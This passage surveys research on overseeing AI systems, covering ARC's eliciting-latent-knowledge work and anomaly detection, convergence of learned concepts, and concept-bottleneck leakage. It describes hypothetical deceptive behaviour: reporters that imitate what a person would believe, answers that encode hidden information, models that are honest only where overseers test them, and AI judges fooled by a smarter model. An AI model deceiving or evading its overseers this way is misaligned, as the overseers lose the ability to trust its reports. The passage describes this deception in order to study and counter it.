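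The counterexamples rely heavily on predictors for which translating is harder than simulating a person, so they don't show how well the penalties would work on real networks. Christiano and colleagues expected a practical attempt to use many of these ideas. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand far better what makes it difficult. Christiano gave a 25% chance of a major advance within a year that would change their whole picture.

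### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to propose training methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it dealt with every counterexample the Center had listed by then. Most submissions explored approaches the Center had already considered.

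One group of proposals rewarded varied answers. The simulator gives the same answer whenever two worlds look the same on camera, so training could favor reporters whose answers are hard to predict or change with the predictor's internal state. The Center replied that a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates arbitrary choices. Such a reporter works out which histories a person would think possible after seeing the video, and uses the seed to pick one. If a person would be 99.9% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter answers "stolen" for about one internal state in a thousand, regardless of whether the diamond was stolen.

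Other entrants tried to reward useful variation in the reporter's answers. They proposed giving the answers to a second AI with limited computing power and scoring the reporter by how well that AI performed some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal values. Random choices would give the second AI little help, but the reporter could help it by using a code. It could pass information through its choice of wording, or through invented answers to questions people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers can restrict the wording and drop irrelevant questions. But whenever tampering is plausible, the video leaves many relevant details unsettled, including whether tampering occurred, and a reporter could encode information in its answers about those details. The Center regarded this as a substantially more pessimistic assumption than its earlier ones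 and gave prizes to the proposals that forced it to adopt the assumption.

Another idea was to require continuity. In one example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The world has barely changed since the ninth attempt, so an honest translator's answers barely change, but the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalize such jumps wherever the predictor's internal state has moved only slightly. But a small change in that state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny edit, yet an honest translator's answer has to jump.

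Several entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, each starting from the last. For a simple predictor, honest translation may well be the easiest method to learn, and each later step would need only a small update. The Center noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting alongside the first, as when a program that tracks cells in the Game of Life starts to track whole moving patterns as well. The translator then needs a whole new set of translations at once, and it could be easier to simulate a person for that part. The resulting hybrid would be honest about only some of what the predictor represents, and overseers who tested it only on the older part would find nothing wrong.

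### Extending a concept from a few clear cases

An argument written in response to the Center's request for feedback takes a different approach and starts by assuming that someone has solved the problem. It defines a successful method as one that guarantees two things about the reporter it produces. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". After training on a limited set of easy cases that people label perfectly, it must also correctly answer "yes" to at least one case outside that set.

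Let $B_0$ be the cases where people can already confirm a "yes", and let $B_1$ be the cases where the new reporter answers "yes". Neither contains a mistake, so $B_0 \cup B_1$ contains none, and it is larger than $B_0$. People can add the new cases to the training data, train another predictor and repeat:

$$B_0 \subset B_0 \cup B_1 \subset B_0 \cup B_1 \cup B_2 \subset \dots$$

If a suitable predictor can be found in every round, the process cannot settle until it answers every case correctly. A finite, narrow set of examples would then have determined how the concept applies in every case.

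This is strange because people extend their concepts partly according to what they want. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, molecules included. The organs would all look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A diamond mirrored in the same way would be as good as the original. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, a method apparently has to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, but its training data contained only answers to plain factual questions. It is unclear where the extra information came from, and according to the argument, this is a reason to suspect that no method can meet both guarantees. The argument is not a proof, because it doesn't derive a formal contradiction or show that the repeated rounds would ever reach their end point.

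Critics replied that the true concept need not cover every case. If somebody takes a diamond apart and reassembles it molecule by molecule, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the vault can choose a plan for which the answer is clear. The set of confirmed cases would then not grow beyond the clear ones. On this view, the argument is puzzling only because it sets ambiguous cases aside at the start and later includes them again. The assumption that a suitable predictor can always be found also gets stronger as the range of cases widens, so an absurd conclusion may mean that the assumption is false.

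The defenders answered that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of values. A reporter would have to treat rotating a dog as harmless and mirroring it as a reason for doubt, although both are simple geometric operations. One critic countered that some extensions, such as anything that follows logically from the training examples, are safe on weak assumptions.

The critics seem right that useful translation remains possible, because the SmartVault mostly needs answers in cases that are clear but that people cannot label. The defenders still have a point about guarantees, since nobody in the exchange gave a rule for recognising when a case is no longer clear. Whether a case is clear also depends largely on the question. After the operation, "Is the dog healthy?" has no clear answer, but "Will the dog be able to eat?" does, though someone has to think of asking it.

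### Detecting an unusual reason

By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center had moved away from penalties. In the Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano described a way to catch tampering without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). Researchers collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. They look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts such a steady picture of a diamond in those cases. On a new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture.

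The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the atoms have moved, so the explanation fails. Christiano argued that it fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the arrangement lasts because it withstands small disturbances, but in this case a huge disturbance happened to restore it.

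In symbols, $f(x)$ is some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether the predicted video shows a safe diamond, and $D$ is the trusted set. The task is to say how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

on a new input $x^*$ comes from the reasons that normally make $f$ vary. This is not the same as spotting odd inputs. A bizarre input may be handled in the usual way, and an ordinary one in an unusual way.

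The plan needs a definition of "explanation". Christiano did not expect anyone to prove facts like the persistence of objects from the weights of a complex predictor. Instead of proofs, the Center turned to heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. The Center would also need a procedure for finding such arguments in a trained network, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible.

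Events that are unfamiliar but harmless are another difficulty. Suppose the trusted cases include no nanobots. A robber sends in a swarm of them to steal the diamond, and the vault's own swarm shoots them down before they get out. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. A strict detector raises a false alarm, while a lenient one might miss a real theft.

Researchers at the Center considered using the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look incoherent. If half the steps of a plan to fake the cameras are deleted, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none, whereas deleting half the steps of an honest plan may leave the pedestal empty, but the cameras will still agree. However, the cameras can also disagree when a robber attacks them and the vault honestly defends them, because removing half the defence leaves half the cameras faked. The researchers had no solution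 for that case. In early tests on language models, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors that did well on some tasks but none that worked across all models and tasks.

Anomaly detection avoids much of the translation. Nobody has to learn what node 38 stands for, and the explanation need not use human words. Overseers instead bring in the human concept by choosing the trusted cases. If those cases include unnoticed thefts, the "normal" explanation will include them too. Overseers also learn from an alarm only that something is different, so they still have to find out whether it matters.

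### Estimating rare failures

The Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025). It aims to estimate how often a network will produce a catastrophic output, and to do so better than by running the network on random inputs. The estimate would again rest on an explanation of the network's structure, written in a formal language. An algorithm would read this explanation, so it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

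As an illustration, suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18} .$$

Finding this by testing random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

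The Center also wants its estimates never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, since a model could behave well only on the inputs that people check. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0 over all $2^n$ possible inputs, but a hundred tests each give 1. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. The Center's kind of estimator would give $100/2^n$, and would move to 1 only when given a structural reason why the other inputs should behave the same way.

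So far the clearest successes are with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a calculation from the weights can estimate a network's average output more efficiently than sampling when the network is a wide multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights, and an explanation has to capture that structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes recording the structure as it forms during training. A finished network might in the worst case be as opaque as a program scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, which most cryptographers believe is possible.

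According to the same account, anomaly detection is an optional part of the plan and mostly on hold, and "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". The plan does require a rule that scores outputs, or states of the world, as good or bad, but the Center has spent very little time on this recently. The simple scheme in *Competing with sampling* uses a group of AI models to judge whether an output is catastrophic, and the Center acknowledges that a smarter model could fool them. Those judges would be in much the same position as the people who watch the SmartVault's videos. A perfect estimate of how often they will raise the alarm is an estimate of how often something terrible will happen only if they can recognise it. With the estimation work, people don't have to understand the network's internals, but somebody still has to connect "catastrophe" to what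 the network represents or does.

None of this is the training method that Christiano and colleagues hoped to be close to finding by the end of 2022, and researchers disagree about whether the new approach will produce one. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, raises the problem that no search has the capacity to explain everything a large network does. The search must cover a hidden scheme to deceive people, which may not contribute to the network's performance, while skipping countless other details that don't contribute either. A researcher who had since returned to the Center replied that most of the questions raised there had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025.

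Christiano returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the work as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. The plan requires this, but he gives it less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance that the Center will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of learning that within six to twelve months.

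## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

The Alignment Research Center designs its methods for the worst case, in which a network's internals have no simple relation to anything a person would recognise. Overseers would have much less to worry about if most models learned roughly the concepts that people already use. Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued for a version of this idea, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in one part of the world makes no difference far away. For example, a car contains a vast number of atoms, but a pedestrian across the street needs to know little more than its position and speed. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners will converge on approximately the same ones.

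*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that different learners arrive at the same concepts from a more specific mathematical claim, that redundant information is the right description of those shared concepts. Information is redundant in this sense when many parts of the world each carry a copy of it.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns the idea into a theorem about two learners, Alice and Bob. Both observe the same two pieces of data, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make identical predictions about them. But they may explain the data with different latent variables, which are quantities they infer rather than observe. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

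The first condition is mediation. A variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the two pieces if they are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) .$$

The second condition is redundancy. A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if either piece alone determines it, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. For example, a bike's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch shows the colour. A natural latent meets both conditions, as temperature does for a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant chunk.

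The central result is that any mediator $\Lambda$ determines any redundant variable $\Lambda'$. For a fixed value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both always equal $\Lambda'$, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows just one value of $\Lambda'$, which makes $\Lambda'$ a function of $\Lambda$.

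Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variable mediates, because a good explanation should account for everything the two pieces have in common. If Alice's variable is natural, then Bob's variable determines hers. If Bob's is natural too, each is a function of the other. No weaker condition guarantees Alice that Bob's variable determines hers, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable. Both mediate trivially, and Alice's variable is a function of each only if it is redundant.

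Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure, in bits, how far the two pieces are from being independent given $\Lambda$, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that either piece leaves. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}} ,$$

where $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains for someone who knows $\Lambda$.

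### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose that a coin has an unknown probability $p$ of landing heads, and somebody flips it 1,000 times. The flips are independent given $p$, so $p$ mediates between the first 500 and the last 500. It is also approximately redundant, because either half gives an estimate of $p$ with a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022 .$$

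If the true bias is 0.70, one half of the data might give an estimate of 0.69 and the other 0.71. Two learners, each trained on a different half, should both find the bias and nearly agree on its value, even if they label it differently.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate a similar case in bits. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and asks whether most of the first batch were heads. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit for complete ignorance. Mediation holds exactly, so the bias determines the answer to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

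People can easily define the concept "an even number of heads in all 1,000 flips" and check it by counting, but it fails the redundancy condition about as badly as a concept can. Someone who has counted the heads in the first half still needs to know whether the second half has an even or odd number. Those two possibilities are very nearly equally likely unless the coin almost always lands the same way. Each half alone leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this concept. A learner could predict coin flips as well as possible without ever representing it.

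Some concepts that matter to overseers may fail the test in the same way. A hairline fracture might show in only one small patch of an X-ray, and the rest of the film would not reveal it. The fracture would pass the test if the two pieces of data were two films of the same wrist, so whether a concept is natural depends on how one divides the data. The SmartVault is a harder case, because if a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, no later stretch of video shows whether the stone on the pedestal is the original.

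The guarantee is also weaker than it appears. Bob's variable could be the raw data, in which case "Alice's variable is a function of Bob's" means only that her concept can be computed from the data. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated this function is, and the argument about the human simulator relies on a complicated translation. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents more directly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so using it helps a system that can pass only limited information between its parts. They present this as an intuition, and say that learners would still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The assumption of identical predictions may also fail, most obviously when a model predicts better than the expert who oversees it.

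### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) looked for convergence in trained networks and proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare photographs and sentences to the shadows in Plato's cave, and suggest that models trained on either recover the same world behind them. They offer three main reasons. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Third, deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and they expect this bias to grow stronger with size, which would narrow the options further.

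Nobody can compare two networks number by number, because each has its own internal coordinates. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network places close together. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture they found the ten nearest other pictures in the vision model's representation, and for its caption the ten nearest other captions in the language model's. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common:

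$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{vision}}(i) \cap N_{\text{language}}(i)|}{k}, \qquad k = 10 .$$

Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher on similarity to vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks also had representations more like one another's. But the highest score between vision and language was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the best models shared between one and two neighbours in ten. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

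They also acknowledged several limits. A caption leaves out much of what a picture contains, and a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", so vision and language models may never share enough information to converge fully. Systems built for one narrow task may also rely on shortcuts that have little to do with reality. This second limit could matter a good deal for oversight, since many of the models that experts check have narrow tasks, such as classifying a single disease.

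### Replications and criticism

Later work has cast doubt on how much of the convergence is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Wider layers produce more chance similarity. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best pair, having more pairs raises the reported score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions, recomputing the best score each time, and counting only the excess over what shuffled captions usually produce.

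Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language-model capability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among inputs, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

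In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbours. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, and a language model the caption of a car of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the agreement score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the method did not cause the drop. Agreement between vision and language models held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the set, to 1% of its items. The original score used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it had measured agreement on broad categories.

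Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the old trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026) traced part of this result to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. Their best score rose from 0.143 on those captions to above 0.3 with careful human descriptions, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. Stronger language models again tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.66 with a test of general knowledge). This trend held when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, which suggests that clean captions matter more than long ones, but it did not appear for a test of mathematical reasoning. Herbst and colleagues still used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their results restore the trend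 for broad categories but do not resolve the disagreement over finer distinctions. Overseers often need to draw fine distinctions, such as between a harmless and a dangerous lesion.

Other recent work supports convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under one family of training methods, models of two different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation if two conditions hold. Both modalities must depict the same world, and training must treat the same states of that world as related in both modalities. Photographs and ordinary text meet these conditions only in part, which would explain why models trained on them agree only partially.

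In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each of a set of words, the direction inside a language model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Across 23 language models from five families, the arrangement of these directions had an average similarity of 0.78, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0. Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between two models on some of the words and used it to transfer the directions of others. The transferred directions had 92% of the effect that the best linear map could achieve. They also took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a second model's representation of a dog photograph. The second model then reported an elephant. This is better evidence of shared concepts than a count of neighbours, but the words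 are common ones, and different models learn their use from much the same text.

### Models compared with people

Studies of human similarity judgements often use an odd-one-out task, in which participants see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. To test a network on the same task, researchers compute how similar each pair of pictures is in the network's representation and treat the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Random choices would match a person's a third of the time.

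Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, varied how closely related the pictures in each set of three were. When two pictures showed the same kind of thing and the third did not, many models matched people about as well as people matched one another. The models did much worse when all three pictures came from broadly different categories. In those cases, standard vision models gave the majority human answer 36% to 57% of the time, while people agreed with one another 62% of the time. In one model's representations, lizards were close to plants and fruit with a similar texture, colour or background.

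This gap was easy to narrow. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one model to reproduce a set of human judgements, used it to label many new triplets, and trained other models on those labels. The retrained models matched the majority answer in 66% to 69% of the broad cases. They could exceed the agreement between people because a majority answer is less erratic than any one person's. They also classified images better from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons, so human-like structure did not generally reduce performance. But the improvement came from human judgements, and ordinary training had not produced it even in some of the strongest vision models available.

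A single percentage does not show which properties a model relies on. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects with 20 million choices computed from an image classifier. The researchers looked for the smallest set of properties that could account for each set of choices, and found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Raters judged the human dimensions to be mainly about meaning, such as "food" or "technology". More of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as "round" or "stringy", or about both. Four other networks showed the same bias.

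A direct comparison showed that the network's dimensions differed substantially from the human ones, even though many of them looked interpretable. People could name them, and images generated to maximise a dimension seemed to fit its name. A convincing label and good examples can therefore hide from an overseer that a concept only roughly matches the human one.

Some evidence suggests that the concepts models have in common are also the ones they share with people. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* broke down the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred across models. People found the recurring dimensions easier to interpret. In the odd-one-out task, the more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices, and the other half predicted 37%. The difference is reliable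 but small, and even the shared dimensions were not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

Another way to compare people and models is to look at their mistakes, since two observers who are nearly always right will agree whatever cues they use. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, analysed how people and models classified the same blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures into 16 categories. They grouped the distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy, and excluded the most extreme ones from the comparison with models because people could only guess.

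Their main measure, error consistency, asks whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracy alone would predict. To take invented numbers, if two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pictures. If the real figure is 84%, their error consistency is

$$\frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5 .$$

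A second measure asks how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Under mild distortion, though, several models came close on the second measure, so a picture that misled people towards a particular wrong answer often misled these models in the same way. Models that had learned from both images and text were the most consistently human-like. A model's apparent likeness to people also depended partly on how hard the pictures were. Among the remaining models, convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small local patterns, resembled people more under mild distortion, while transformers did so under severe distortion.

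### From similar models to a shared safety concept

Two models may agree because both have learned real features of the world, or because they learned the same shortcuts from the same data. Suppose a clinic uses its portable X-ray machine for the sickest patients. Two classifiers trained on the clinic's X-rays could both learn to recognise the machine, and would then agree closely with each other while a radiologist objected to both. In the experiments by Muttenthaler and colleagues, models with different training histories became much more alike after learning from the same human-like labels. That shared influence was a good one, but a shared flaw in the data could also produce agreement. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that behave like people, which could also push designs towards similar results.

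Learners of one kind can also agree closely with each other and still differ from learners of another kind. Koepke and colleagues gave language models detailed descriptions of pictures and compared how the models ranked the similarity of items within a category. The rankings of six language models correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Vision models also agreed closely with one another. But over the full set of pictures, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the level found among vision models. Human experts may differ from both groups. The studies with human participants don't settle this, because they used pictures of everyday objects, which people can sort without professional training, and a match on "animal" or "food" is weak evidence of a match on "enlarged heart".

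Even a high similarity between a model and an expert would not show that they share any particular concept. Imagine two representations with 100 independent directions of equal variance. They have 99 directions in common. The last one tracks tampering in the first representation and something unrelated in the second. With plenty of data, their similarity on the linear form of CKA is

$$\frac{99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100}} = 0.99 .$$

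Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two representations are, can give a nearly perfect score even when one of them lacks the concept an overseer needs. In practice, a few broad directions can count for far more than the rest. In one analysis by Koepke and colleagues, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, so a rare or subtle property would hardly affect the score.

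*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A state that responds to horses, and also to cows on a dark night, might represent "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Measures of how two representations vary together cannot settle which. Nor can they show whether a feature represents "the diamond is safe" or "the diamond looks safe".

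Low overall similarity is an equally unreliable sign that a given concept is missing. Vision and language models share few close neighbours in large collections of pictures, but Murphy and Brostow still managed to steer an image classifier that had never trained on text. They took the direction for an object's name from a language model and rotated it to fit the classifier's representations.

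## Models restricted to human concepts

Developers can require a model to use an overseer's concepts by building it to first identify which concepts on a list apply, then base its prediction only on those. A radiologist could then see whether the model had detected a bone spur on an X-ray, and what it would have predicted if it hadn't.

### From image to concepts to prediction

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. The first part of their model, $g$, takes an input $x$ and scores each concept on the list, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The second part, $f$, receives only these scores and predicts the outcome, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. In one task, $g$ scored ten features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $f$ used the scores to predict the grade of arthritis.

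Training needs examples in which people have labelled both the concepts and the outcome. Developers can train the two parts independently, giving $f$ the true concept labels, or train $g$ first and then train $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. They can also train both at once by minimising

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big) ,$$

where $L_Y$ measures errors in the outcome, $L_C$ measures errors in each concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. This joint training can shift the concept scores in any way that improves the final prediction, as long as the improvement outweighs the penalty for wrong concepts.

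An overseer can correct the concept scores from which the model computes its grade. If $g$ scores a bone spur as present and the radiologist sees that it is a flaw in the film, she changes that score and $f$ recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they raised accuracy well above that of an unrestricted model. A correction shows how a concept affects the model's grade, but not how it affects the patient. Swelling, for example, could be an excellent predictor of arthritis without causing it.

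The restriction did little harm to accuracy in these experiments. The jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on the scale of knee grades, slightly lower than the unrestricted model's 0.441. In photographs of 200 bird species, it misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for the unrestricted model and 24.0% for a bottleneck with independently trained parts.

However, the concept lists suited these tasks unusually well. Radiologists themselves use the ten knee features to assign the grade. For the birds, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every member the same labels for the 112 attributes, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings.

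### When the list is incomplete

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured how missing concepts affect accuracy. They trained classifiers on the true concept values rather than on images. With the full lists of concepts, the classifiers got nearly every case right, both for the birds and for a set of possibly malignant skin lesions. When the researchers removed a significant fraction of the concepts, accuracy fell to 84% on both tasks. A model that classified images using only the remaining concepts could not do much better, however accurately it identified them.

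*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept lists are normal outside research datasets. Expert labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need. A list without "scales", for example, makes it hard to recognise a reptile. Developers can ask a language model to write the list, but the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted ones. This suggests that these lists are also incomplete.

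### Scores that carry extra information

Many trained bottlenecks are more accurate than their concepts should allow. This happens through leakage, in which a concept score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

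Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage in an extreme case. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct answer to both was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the true concept labels would have given 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%.

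The scores could leak this information because they were continuous. Even when a network gives "4" a low score for every image, the exact score varies with the image's shape. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main way in which the images differed from one another, and that single property was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept network was trained without labels for odd and even, so leakage does not require joint training.

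The problem is worse when a concept is missing and the model is trained jointly. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was positive when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the bottleneck had only two of them. Those two determine the outcome when they agree, but when they disagree it depends on the missing concept, and a prediction based only on those two is a guess. This limits the AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) to 0.875. The trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because both of its scores also carried information about the third concept. Adding a spare, unlabelled score to hold the missing concept did not reliably help.

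Leakage undermines an overseer's ability to understand the model's reasoning by reading its concept scores, and to correct that reasoning by changing them. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the score for tumour grade. A clinician who reads the scores will not see that information. If she corrects the grade, she also erases or alters it, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

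### Measuring leakage

Measuring concept accuracy does not reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted over 99% of concepts and about 99% of outcomes correctly. When they replaced the models' concept scores with the true concept values, one model predicted outcomes as accurately as those values allow, while the other's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower.

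They proposed to measure leakage directly. For concept $i$, the concepts-task leakage is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right) .$$

Here $I(\hat{c}_i; y)$ is how much the model's score reduces uncertainty about the outcome, $I(c_i; y)$ is the same for the true concept, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome. In the digit experiment, the true value of "is 4" never varied, so $I(c_i; y)$ was zero and any information the score carried about odd and even would count as leakage. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Across eight datasets, the task measure had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when true values replaced their scores. Leakage was higher with incomplete concept lists in 14 of the 15 comparisons. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen,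 Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposed another measure based on information theory and tested it mainly on synthetic data.

But a low leakage score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with by far the lowest task leakage, 0.0017, predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores leaked almost nothing because the model didn't use them to predict the outcome. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a test that should expose such a model. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the images, and retrains the model. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should drop to chance, which is 10% for ten categories.

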